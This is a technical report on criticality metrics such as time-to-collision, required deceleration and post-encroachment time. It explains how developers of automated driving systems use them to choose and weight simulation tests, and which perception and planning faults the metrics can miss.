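# Criticality metrics for choosing driving tests, and the failures of learned systems they can miss

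## How driving scenarios are scored for criticality

A criticality metric is a number, computed from the positions and movements of road users, that indicates how close a traffic situation is to a collision. Traffic researchers devised the best-known metrics in the 1970s to study human drivers. Developers of automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, now rely on them too. Developers can test an ADS in only a tiny fraction of the situations it may meet on the road, so they use criticality metrics to pick out situations that look dangerous and to judge afterwards how close a test came to a crash.

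### Why developers do not simply count miles

The obvious way to test a driver is to count its crashes on the road, and this works well for a system already in service. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles driven by the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. By September 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles, and the company said it had had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

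Counts like these come too late to decide whether a new version of the software is fit for release, and they are slow to reveal rare faults. If a fault causes one serious crash in every 100 million miles, a fleet still has about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without such a crash. A developer therefore needs about 300 million miles without one to rule out the fault with 95% confidence. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, testing a single version of the software would take a year and a half on roads shared with the public.

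Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it impossible to find every rare case on the road, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, so the company also looks for them in simulation. Its engineers found that replaying recorded traffic was not good enough, because the recorded cars do not react to the automated vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next. If it brakes, for example, the simulated car behind has to brake too.

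The unit of this kind of testing is the scenario, a stretch of traffic lasting seconds to minutes, described by the road, the road users and their movements. In one scenario, a van pulls into the lane just ahead of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test, from whose position testers score the situation). Testers can change the gap, the two speeds, when the van starts to move and how sharply it steers. Ten values for each of these five quantities already make 100,000 tests of one manoeuvre on one piece of road, so testers have to choose which ones to run.

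### The learned parts of the system under test

A driving system has to detect, predict and plan. Detection turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, with the type, position and speed of each. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle. Engineers call any of these parts a learned component if its behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. An error in an early step affects the later ones. If the detector mistakes a person about to cross for a signpost, the predictor will treat it as stationary, and even a planner that works perfectly will drive on.

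These parts are less separate than they used to be. According to Waymo, the industry at first built a separate module for each job, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or noticing a light turning green. The company has since moved to fewer, larger models. An end-to-end planner goes furthest, using a single neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. Waymo doesn't use that design, arguing that nobody can easily see how such a network reaches its decisions. It also runs a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

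Criticality metrics use only the positions and movements of road users, so they apply in the same way whether a car is driven by a human, a set of software modules or one large neural network.

### What counts as a criticality metric

The standard survey of the field is by Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*. They take criticality to mean "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". A metric is then a function κ that assigns to a traffic scene S at a time t a value on some chosen scale:

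κ : S × ℝ⁺ → O, where O ⊆ ℝ ∪ {−∞, +∞}

A criticality metric assigns each traffic scene in a set S a value on a scale O, which might be in seconds or in metres per second squared. The scale includes infinite values because some scenes have no finite value, such as the time to collision of two cars that are moving apart. "Metric" is used here in the engineering sense of a measure, not the mathematical sense of a distance function.

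A scene is a single instant. To score a whole scenario, a tester computes the metric at every instant and reduces the series to one number, often the worst value reached. The choice of number affects how scenarios compare, because a car that follows too closely for a minute can have the same worst value as one that has a single bad half-second, but a very different average.

*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the online catalogue that accompanies the survey, covers 43 metrics. Each entry includes grades for sensitivity (the share of truly critical situations that the metric flags) and specificity (the share of harmless situations that it does not flag). Most grades are words such as "medium" or "high" and reflect expert judgement. Actual rates would depend on how a developer implements the metric and on the traffic.

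The discussion below relies mainly on three of the 43 metrics, all of which have roots in the study of traffic conflicts. Researchers who wanted to know whether a junction was dangerous had the same problem that ADS developers have now, because too few crashes happen at any one place to judge it by counting them. Westhofen and colleagues credit General Motors with popularising the counting of conflicts instead, in 1968. Observers often identified conflicts by watching for drivers braking, which is a crude sign because people brake for many reasons. In the 1970s, researchers tried to find something they could measure.

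### Time-to-collision

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed to grade near misses by the time left until the two vehicles would collide. This is time-to-collision, or TTC. For one vehicle approaching another in the same lane, with a gap d and a closing speed Δv, it is

TTC = d / Δv

as long as Δv is positive; otherwise it is infinite. A car at 20 m/s that is 30 m behind a lorry doing 10 m/s has a TTC of 3 s. The formula rests on the assumption that neither driver changes speed or course. Westhofen and colleagues give a more general version, in which a motion model predicts both paths and TTC is the earliest moment at which the predicted distance between the two reaches zero. The model may be a straight line at constant speed or something more elaborate, and the answer is only as good as the model.

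The threshold for a low TTC varies between studies. Westhofen's catalogue lists 1 s (Hayward, 1972; Huber, 2020), 1.5 s (El-Basyouny, 2013; Sacchi, 2016) and 3 s (Autey, 2012), all used to separate recorded events into groups. Junietz (2018) gives 1.22 s as the point at which a situation counts as critical. A threefold difference in the threshold greatly changes how many scenes fall below it, so calling a scenario "critical by TTC" means little without stating the threshold.

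The catalogue's entry *Time To Collision (TTC)* rates the metric's sensitivity as medium and its specificity as high. If a constant-speed prediction ends in a collision, the scene is usually dangerous, but many dangerous scenes produce no such prediction. Westhofen and colleagues consider TTC well suited to one car following another and advise against relying on it alone at urban junctions.

It is still widely used. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (2025) applies it to testing perception software. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, part of the manual for a commercial driving-test tool, lists it and required deceleration among the built-in measures.

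### Required deceleration

Required deceleration is the minimum constant deceleration needed to avoid contact. It measures how much effort avoiding the crash would take, while TTC measures only the time left. Traffic researchers also call it the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, or DRAC.

The formula follows from school mechanics. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate a while the obstacle keeps its speed. The closing speed then falls from Δv to zero in Δv/a seconds. Over that time it averages Δv/2, so the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2a). Braking is just sufficient when this equals the gap d that was there at the start:

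a = Δv² / (2d)

For a stationary obstacle Δv is simply the car's own speed, which gives the familiar speed squared over twice the distance. Since TTC is d/Δv, one can replace d with Δv × TTC, and the expression becomes

a = Δv / (2 × TTC)

Required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. The factor of two appears because a car that brakes evenly covers the gap at half its initial closing speed on average, so it has twice the TTC to bring the closing speed to zero.

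If the vehicle ahead is itself braking, the ego vehicle has to match that as well. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, add the leader's deceleration to the expression above. Two cars at the same speed, with the front one slowing at 3 m/s², have at that instant an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of 3 m/s². (Anyone who takes the formula from Westhofen's catalogue should check the sign. The version for constant acceleration there adds a term that it ought to subtract, and yields zero for every approach to an obstacle at steady speed.)

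The catalogue again lists several thresholds. Huber used 3.4 m/s² in 2020 to classify scenarios. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets 5 m/s² for its emergency manoeuvre, and Stellet gave 6 m/s² for automatic emergency braking in 2016. The upper limit is the most the tyres can deliver on the given road surface. Hupfer's 1997 scale classes values below 1 m/s² as adaptation by the driver, 1 to 2 as reaction, 2 to 4 as considerable reaction, 4 to 6 as heavy reaction, and 6 or more as emergency braking.

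The two metrics depend on speed in different ways, so they can differ on which of two scenes is worse. The table shows a car approaching a stationary obstacle in four cases.

| Speed | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 60 m | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 4 m | 2 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75 m | 2.5 s | 6 m/s² |
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 2 m | 1 s | 1 m/s² |

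The top two rows have the same TTC, yet on Hupfer's scale the fast car needs emergency braking and the slow one needs to do almost nothing. In the bottom two rows, the car moving at walking pace is the more urgent case by TTC, but the car on the motorway needs six times the deceleration.

A TTC limit of 1.5 s and a required-deceleration limit of 3.4 m/s² flag the same scenes at a closing speed of 10.2 m/s (about 37 km/h). Below that speed, the TTC limit flags some scenes that the deceleration limit misses, and above it the reverse is true. A developer who selects tests by TTC alone will therefore tend to collect close encounters at low closing speeds, while one who uses only required deceleration will tend to collect faster ones.

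Neither formula accounts for a system's response time. Wang and colleagues also derive a version with a delay, during which all road users keep moving as before. With a half-second delay, the fast car in the top row has 45 m left when it begins to brake, and the deceleration it needs rises from 7.5 to 10 m/s², which is more than many road surfaces allow.

### Post-encroachment time

TTC can miss close calls where paths cross. A car and a cyclist may pass through the same square metre of a junction less than a second apart, but TTC is infinite unless the prediction puts them there at the same moment. Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, videotaped collisions and conflicts and found that brake application did not adequately describe a conflict. They tried seven other definitions and concluded that at least two explained accidents better.

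Their work is the source of post-encroachment time, or PET, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it:

PET = (time the second road user enters the conflict area) − (time the first one leaves it)

If the cyclist clears the area at 12.0 s and the car enters it at 13.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Westhofen's catalogue cites Várhelyi (1998) for treating less than 1 s as critical and more than 2 s as a normal interaction, and Peesapati (2018) for a critical limit of 1.5 s. PET needs no prediction because it records what happened, but for the same reason it can make a dangerous encounter look safe. If a driver stops dead just short of the cyclist, waits, and then moves off, the PET will be long.

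### Scores before a test and scores after it

PET can be computed only after both road users have passed through the conflict area. Wang and colleagues point out that the lowest TTC in a scenario is likewise known only in retrospect, and that the most critical part is over by the time the vehicles reach it. When a tester computes a metric therefore matters as much as which metric they choose. A selection score is computed before a test to decide whether to run it, while an outcome score is computed afterward from what the ego vehicle did.

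A scenario's score before a system fails is easy to confuse with its score afterwards, which makes criticality metrics look better than they may be. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a trailer that lies across its lane, with a clear view from 150 m away. At 150 m the time to collision (TTC) is 10 s and the required deceleration is 0.75 m/s², and neither value would cross any threshold in the catalogue. If the detector fails to recognise the trailer and the car does not slow down, then at 15 m the TTC is 1 s and the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s². At contact the TTC is zero.

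Time to collision (TTC) gets low just before almost any collision with closing speed, whatever caused it. At a constant closing speed, it falls by one second every second until it reaches zero. So a low TTC just before impact in a set of crashes is no evidence that TTC would have led anyone to test those situations. For that, the scenarios must have looked dangerous by TTC before the system mishandled them.

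The same number can be both an outcome score and a selection score. When a developer searches recordings of human drivers for moments of low time to collision and turns them into tests, the value is an outcome score for the human and a selection score for the automated driving system. This search finds scenes where a person came close to a crash, so it will miss a scene in which people never have trouble, even if a particular detector fails in it every time. Search methods also combine the two roles by using the outcome of one simulated test to choose the next.

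Scores computed moment by moment during a drive can also fail to flag danger in time. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues tested three metrics using hindsight. For each instant of a logged trip, they determined whether the ego vehicle could still have avoided a crash, given what the other vehicle went on to do. A good metric should have raised the alarm by the time a crash became unavoidable. TTC, with its alarm set at 1 s, missed both of the crashes they simulated. In one, a car cut in from the next lane, and it was not the vehicle ahead until it did so. In the other, both vehicles moved into the same lane and the one in front was faster, so there was no closing speed to divide by.

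A more pessimistic metric, which assumes that the other driver will do the worst possible thing, caught the cut-in but missed the other crash. It also raised a false alarm over ordinary overtaking. Three simple scenarios cannot show how often such errors happen. Yan and colleagues assumed perfect perception, so the misses come from simplifications in the metrics. Some of these simplifications concern how vehicles move, but the pessimistic metric missed the crash because it treats each vehicle as a single circle, which fits a car's outline poorly.

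### Kinematically benign situations

Checking whether learned systems fail where the metrics show little danger requires a threshold for "little danger", and the literature has no agreed one. In this report, "kinematically benign", a term coined here, describes a situation in which braking at less than about 3 m/s², starting as soon as the hazard can be sensed, would avoid contact.

The figure is slightly below the 3.4 m/s² that Huber used and well below the 5 m/s² in the UN regulation. It falls in the "considerable reaction" band of Hupfer's scale, which means firm braking that passengers would notice but much gentler than an emergency stop. A car at 15 m/s must therefore have at least 37.5 m to stop, and one at 30 m/s must have at least 150 m.

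Scoring starts when the hazard is within range and in view of the sensors, whether or not the software recognizes it. If scoring started at recognition, every late recognition would make an easy situation look hard, and the score would hide the detector's failure. The trailer in the road is therefore a benign case, but a child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s is not, because even a car that responded instantly would have to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time.

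The definition leaves out the system's reaction time, which matters most at low speed. Half a second of delay raises the braking required in a borderline case from 3 to about 3.3 m/s² at 30 m/s, but to 4.3 m/s² at 10 m/s. The definition also assumes that the car can brake at 3 m/s², which may not be possible on ice. "Benign" refers only to the braking, since a car at walking pace can still kill someone it runs over.

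A metric can also flag a benign situation as critical. The car in the bottom row of the table is 2 m from an obstacle and moving at 2 m/s. It counts as benign because it needs to brake at only 1 m/s² to stop in time, yet its TTC of 1 s is below most of the thresholds in use. A tester could well have picked this scenario using TTC but would have passed it over using required deceleration.

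## How the scores choose tests and weight their results

Developers use criticality scores to choose which scenarios to run and to estimate from the results how often a system would fail on the road. The simplest method is to keep the segments of recorded driving that score beyond a threshold. Developers can also search for critical scenarios by repeatedly changing a scenario to make its score worse. In importance sampling, they run risky scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then correct the measured failure rate for the excess.

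### Filtering recorded driving

Most recorded driving is of little use to a tester. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, the recording car never moves in 20% of clips, and 30% of clips begin with no other road user within 10 m.

A developer filters such recordings by cutting them into segments that each show one manoeuvre, computing a metric for every segment and discarding the segments on the safe side of a limit. A simulator can then replay the rest with the automated system in place of the human driver. The developer can instead use the recordings to map what happens in traffic, and apply the limit to that map.

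In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues draw such a map for cars that cut in ahead of the ego vehicle. They describe each cut-in by the gap and speed difference when the other car starts to move over, compute the required deceleration, and sort the cases into five risk levels. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they set the boundaries between these levels according to how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

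| Risk level | Braking needed, compared with the human drivers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Within the gentlest 20% of responses | None |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Medium | In the hardest 10% but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | In the hardest 1% | Yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | Harder than any human managed | None |

Liu and colleagues give the trivial level no tests because they assign it a risk of zero. They assume that a system which passes one test will very probably pass similar ones, and that an easy test covers a wider range of similar cases than a hard one. They set the radius of that range to one divided by the risk, so it is infinite at zero risk. In the cut-in example they also set the chance of a hidden failure within the range to zero. The 95% confidence they attach to a pass therefore depends on the system behaving similarly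 in similar situations, which a learned component may not do.

The remaining tests were hard enough to expose many faults. Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed all 36 cut-in tests but only six of the 14 driving skills on the list. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests in which one crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

The trivial level is also fairly narrow. The gentlest human responses to a cut-in probably involved hardly any braking, so many kinematically benign cases, which need braking of up to about 3 m/s², would be rated low or higher and tested. A fixed limit of 3.4 m/s², applied when the hazard comes into view, would exclude all of them.

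Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as a reason to test ordinary driving as well as rare emergencies. The finding doesn't show that gentle braking would have prevented those crashes, since a routine cut-in on a dry road can still require a hard stop.

A threshold can also depend on the surroundings. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the University of Wisconsin, point out in *How corner is a corner case?* that a post-encroachment time (PET) of one second may be extreme in sparse traffic and normal in dense traffic. They specify a percentile instead, such as the most critical tenth of the futures that could plausibly follow from a given moment. Their generator came within five percentile points of the specified value in 1,422 of 1,440 cases.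 Using percentiles makes criticality comparable between places, but the ranking is still based on PET.

### Searching for the worst case

Unlike a filter, which can only return recorded situations, a search can produce new ones. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) describe the usual loop in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. The tester picks starting values for the scenario's parameters, the simulator runs it, and a metric scores the run. An optimiser then uses all the scores so far to choose the next values. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past runs and picks new values that look promising or poorly explored.

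In one scenario from Schütt and colleagues, the ego vehicle turns right across the path of a pedestrian while a truck and another car block the view. The search varied where the ego vehicle started, how long the pedestrian waited and how fast the other car drove, to find the smallest distance or the lowest worst-case TTC. After about 400 runs, the critical cases formed a narrow band in which the car and the pedestrian reached the crossing at the same time. Schütt and colleagues propose thinning out the runs in which the pedestrian crosses after the car has gone, which they consider less significant because the two barely interact.

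An optimiser needs a score like this because collisions are too rare to guide it. If 500 runs in a row end without a crash, counting crashes doesn't help choose the next test, but TTC still separates the near misses from the other runs.

In 2026, Wu and colleagues built a search on the same principle. They trained a neural network to insert one extra vehicle into a traffic scene and to choose where it starts and where it is heading. The network receives 1 point if the ego vehicle then causes a collision. It receives between 0.40 and 0.85 if the ego vehicle's TTC drops below 3 s, with more for lower values, and at most 0.3 for getting close. Across 12 combinations of driving models, the share of scenes with a TTC below 3 s rose from 1.26% in recorded scenes to 5.64%, and collisions caused by the ego vehicle rose from 0.15% to 0.97%.

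A search rewarded partly for low TTC finds more collisions, but collisions don't rise in proportion to the number of low-TTC scenes. In traffic made up of simple rule-based drivers, TTC fell below 3 s in 14.1% of the generated scenes for a learned planner and 6.3% for a rule-based planner, yet each planner caused a collision in just over 2%. Wu and colleagues also found that the failures were mostly specific to the planner they had searched against.

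A search has an advantage over a filter because it uses outcome scores, so it can detect a failure in a scene that looked harmless at the start, such as the unrecognised trailer in the previous section. The optimiser then concentrates on similar scenarios. But the search has to try a scenario with the trailer first. If a fault affects only a small region of otherwise calm scenarios, the scores around it are all good and don't guide the optimiser towards it.

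Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, deal with this by adding a second goal. They look for as many critical scenarios as possible, meaning those in which TTC or braking passes a set limit, but they stop only when the tests cover an agreed share of the whole parameter space. Each test counts as covering a small sphere around it. This forces some testing in calm regions, although only for the parameters the tester has chosen to vary. Ge and colleagues vary the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that also varies the weather and the time of day.

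### Importance sampling

Neither filtering nor searching gives a failure rate for the road. If a system crashes in 3% of the worst scenarios a search can find, nobody can tell from that figure how often it will crash in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate that rate by correcting for how much more often each scenario came up in testing than it does in traffic.

Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test programme. The tester draws n scenarios from q and estimates the probability of a crash, A, as

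P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(A | xᵢ) × W(xᵢ), where W(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

P(A | xᵢ) is the chance of a crash in the i-th scenario. For a single run, the tester enters 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. W is the importance weight, which is the scenario's frequency in real journeys divided by its frequency in tests. If a sudden cut-in occurs once in 10,000 journeys but once in 100 tests, each crash it causes in testing has a weight of 0.01.

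The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as

q(x) > 0 for every x with P(A | x) × P(x) > 0

Every scenario that occurs in traffic and in which the system can fail must have some chance of being drawn. A tester who sets q to zero for all low-criticality scenarios assumes that the system never fails in them. A chance of one in a billion meets the requirement, but a programme of a few thousand tests would almost certainly never draw that scenario.

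*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, describes the best-known system of this kind. Simulated cars surround the ego vehicle and normally behave like recorded human drivers. At certain moments, the car that poses the greatest threat becomes more likely to make a hostile move, such as cutting in. A neural network learns how much to raise that probability at each moment.

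Crashes are so rare that the network would learn almost nothing from ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical moments from its training data and join the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, describes these moments as long spans in which drivers and pedestrians behave responsibly and as expected. In a simulated 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of all time steps and 95.7% of runs entirely.

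Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic, but only about 91,000 in the trained environment. In that environment, the ego vehicle crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, so a typical crash had a weight of about 1/20,000. Feng and colleagues also measured the crash rate by brute force, a direct check that few methods in this field have had. Their 234 million ordinary runs gave a rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, and the weighted estimate agreed with it.

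The check covers the tested driving models, whose crashes came from interactions with other cars, but it does not cover perception. When Feng and colleagues put a real car running Autoware on a test track, the car received the positions of the simulated cars by radio, so its detector could not have missed one.

They define a moment as uncritical if no manoeuvre by the surrounding cars would change the chance of a crash, so an uncritical moment can still be unsafe. For example, a car whose detector has missed a parked trailer will hit it whatever the other cars do. The definition is reasonable for training the other cars, which have nothing to learn from such moments, but it would be a mistake to read the 99.78% as the share of driving in which nothing can go wrong.

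Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier system, use the same approach in the second half of their 2026 assessment. They score each possible manoeuvre by another car as the probability that a human would make it, multiplied by the probability that it would lead to a crash. They do not know the probability of a crash for the system under test, so they calculate it for a model of a human driver. A manoeuvre that confuses the software but would not trouble a person therefore gets no extra tests.

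Autoware's result was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The programme also found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator used in this work, gives an earlier estimate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, from tests that gave Autoware's planner the true positions of all objects.

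### What happens when half the risk is in ordinary traffic

An invented example shows what can go wrong even when the condition on q holds. Suppose 1% of scenarios score as critical, and the system fails in 1 of every 100 of them. The other 99% score as benign, and it fails in 1 of every 10,000. The true failure rate is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000199

or 1.99 in 10,000, split almost evenly between the two groups. A tester with 1,000 tests to spend takes 990 from the critical group.

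| | Critical | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Contribution to the true failure rate | 1.00 in 10,000 | 0.99 in 10,000 |
| Tests | 990 | 10 |
| Importance weight | 0.0101 | 99 |
| Expected number of failures seen | 9.9 | 0.001 |

In 999 of every 1,000 such programmes, the tester sees no benign failures. The critical failures alone then give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining programme, the tester sees one benign failure with a weight of 99, and the estimate rises to about 991 in 10,000, roughly 500 times the true rate. The estimates average exactly to the true rate across all the programmes, but no single estimate is close to it. Their variance is 49 times what 1,000 scenarios drawn at random would give.

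More testing of the same kind doesn't expose the problem quickly. Feng and colleagues aimed for a 90% confidence interval that reaches no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Achieving that precision takes about 30 critical failures, or some 3,000 tests. Only 30 of those tests are benign, so a tester who stops there will almost certainly have a narrow interval around the wrong number. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one benign failure, the tester would need 30,000 benign tests, or three million tests in all.

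The outcome depends on the benign failure rate. If it were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the same split would usually give an answer within the ordinary scatter of the critical results, with about a ninth of the variance of random testing. At 1 in 10,000, the best possible split would put only 9% of the tests in the critical group and reduce the variance by a factor of 1.7. A tester has to know roughly how often the system fails in benign scenarios before deciding to neglect them.

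The same arithmetic applies at a realistic scale, as in Feng and colleagues' highway test. Suppose the driving model also had a fault that doubled its crash rate, with all the extra crashes happening in calm traffic. The test environment leaves calm traffic at its natural frequency, so 91,000 runs would contain 0.014 of these extra crashes on average, which gives about a 1.4% chance of seeing one.

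*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes a problem well known to statisticians. When the test distribution matches the real one poorly, the weights can become highly variable and the failure estimates inaccurate. The usual remedy is to draw some of the tests from natural traffic. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) mixes the two distributions so that, in the long run, the tests sample the whole space densely. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) has a parameter that controls the same trade-off, with low settings that stay close to natural coverage and high settings that rely on a model's estimate of where failures lie.

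Mixing limits how far one benign failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make benign failures easy to find. If the tester in the example draws half of the 1,000 tests from natural traffic, a benign failure has a weight of 2 instead of 99, and seeing one puts the estimate at about ten times the true value instead of 500 times. The expected number of benign failures seen is still only 0.05.

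### The case for testing the hard cases first

Random testing can also fail to find any failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports simulations in which a commercial truck's planner had no failures under random testing. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning then found patterns of noise that made the truck collide with surrounding vehicles. When a system rarely fails and the testing budget is limited, a developer learns more from those collisions than from another million uneventful miles.

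Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems – What Really Matters and What Doesn't*, add that passing an easy test may mean very little. They imagine a car merging into a main road while another car approaches at the same speed. If a collision is possible only when both are within 5 m of the merge point, the two will miss each other whenever their distances from it differ by more than 10 m, even if the merging car doesn't respond to the other. They would therefore count a test only if the ego vehicle would fail it by keeping its speed.

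They object just as strongly to tests that are too hard. In one analysis they cite, the surrounding vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 crashes that a search tool had generated. A low TTC cannot separate these from real faults of the ego vehicle, so Li and colleagues define criticality by what the ego vehicle can still do. For two test cases on the same road layout,

tc′ ≺ tc if safe(tc) ⊆ safe(tc′)

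The set safe(tc) contains all the ways the ego vehicle could get through test case tc safely. Case tc′ is less critical than tc if every safe way through tc is also safe in tc′. The most useful test is the most critical one that the ego vehicle could still get through safely.

For simple merges and crossings, they can calculate that limit. Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 m from the merge point, moving at 3 m/s and able to accelerate at 2.25 m/s². It needs 4 s to get there and arrives at 12 m/s. If the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s, an approaching car must be at least 60 m from the merge point for the ego vehicle to go first. If the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², it also needs 18 m of clear road beyond that point in case the traffic there has stopped. These two distances define the hardest fair test. With larger gaps, every safe manoeuvre remains safe and others become safe too.

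If the system goes first safely with gaps of 60 m and 18 m, a tester would like to conclude that it will do so with any larger gaps, and to skip those tests. That conclusion requires the system to choose consistently between its options, a property Li and colleagues call rationality. Engineers who test conventional hardware usually take this property for granted.

Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems, four modular and four end-to-end, and found that most failures occurred near the limit, where a system must decide whether to wait or go. At crossings with yield signs, seven of the eight systems failed this way in 47% to 72% of the test cases. These results are good evidence for testing the hard cases first.

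But all four end-to-end systems also failed some tests even though they passed harder ones. In the scenario types where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did the same, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. These are percentages of a test grid, not of real traffic, where wide gaps may be far more common than tight ones. Passing a hard test therefore does not guarantee passing easier ones, but it remains unclear how far the failures extend into easy cases, because even the easier tests were not necessarily kinematically benign.

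The ordering can still catch many perception faults. A threshold on required deceleration would discard the case of the trailer across the lane. Li and colleagues would keep it, because a car that holds its speed will crash. They would then move the trailer closer until the car could only just stop in time. If the detector never recognises trailers, this harder version reveals the fault just as well as the easier one.

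Choosing tests by a score based on gaps and speeds will not reveal a fault that depends on something else, such as low sun behind a trailer. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which driving systems passed one test and failed another that differed only in the rotation of the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map. The relative distances and speeds were the same in both tests, so any selection score computed from them would have been the same too.

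## What the formulas cannot register

A criticality metric can reflect only the quantities in its formula. Time-to-collision (TTC), required deceleration and post-encroachment time (PET) use only gaps, closing speeds and times, so a hazard that changes none of these does not change the score. Low sun behind a trailer is one such hazard. Several others have nothing to do with light or cameras and can be shown with simple arithmetic.

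### Objects missing from the list

Nobody can compute a gap to an object that is not on the list. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 8 m/s towards a chain stretched across a driveway 16 m ahead, with a parked van 24 m beyond the chain. With the chain on the list, the TTC is 2 s and the required deceleration is 2 m/s². Without it, the nearest listed object is the van, and the scores are 5 s and 0.8 m/s². If the car does not slow down, its TTC to the van is still 3 s when it hits the chain. An outcome score usually reveals a collision even if the selection score indicated little danger, but both fail when the chain is not on the list. Waymo's robotaxis have hit chains and gates.

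A simulator has a full list of objects, but the software may use only part of it. Ansys' *simulation_framework::evaluator::PredictiveTimeToCollisionCalculator Class Reference* (2025) includes the source code of a TTC calculator from a commercial driving simulator. The code loops through the list of moving objects. Its input format lists barriers and other fixed objects separately, so a car heading straight for a closed gate gets the value for "no collision expected".

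With recorded traffic, the list of objects comes from perception software. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in nuPlan, a public benchmark that tests planners on 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. An offline perception system labelled the recordings, and the planner receives only the objects that were visible to the recording car at the time, so some appear abruptly in front of the simulated car. Any object that the labelling software missed is left out of every score.

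Developers also exclude some objects on purpose. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* documents scores for planners that run on Autoware. Its collision and TTC checks both skip any object whose most probable class is "unknown", because such objects are often short-lived tracking errors. This is sensible, but a classifier might well also label a chain across a driveway "unknown".

### Crossing paths

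TTC also depends on a guess about how each road user will move. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its front is 30 m from the point where its path crosses a cyclist's. The cyclist is 12 m from that point and riding at 5 m/s, so the bicycle arrives after 2.4 s and the car after 3.0 s. If the motion model treats both as points, they never meet, and TTC is infinite. Westhofen and colleagues say that, under such a model, two road users are highly unlikely to reach the same point at exactly the same time, which is why TTC is infinite in so many junction scenes.

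Giving the two road users their real sizes doesn't solve the problem. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the bicycle is 1.8 m long and 0.6 m wide, the back wheel leaves the car's path after 2.76 s and the bumper reaches the bicycle's path after 2.97 s. TTC is still infinite, even though they miss each other by only 0.21 s. If the cyclist rides at 4.5 m/s instead of 5, the car hits the bicycle and TTC is just under 3 s.

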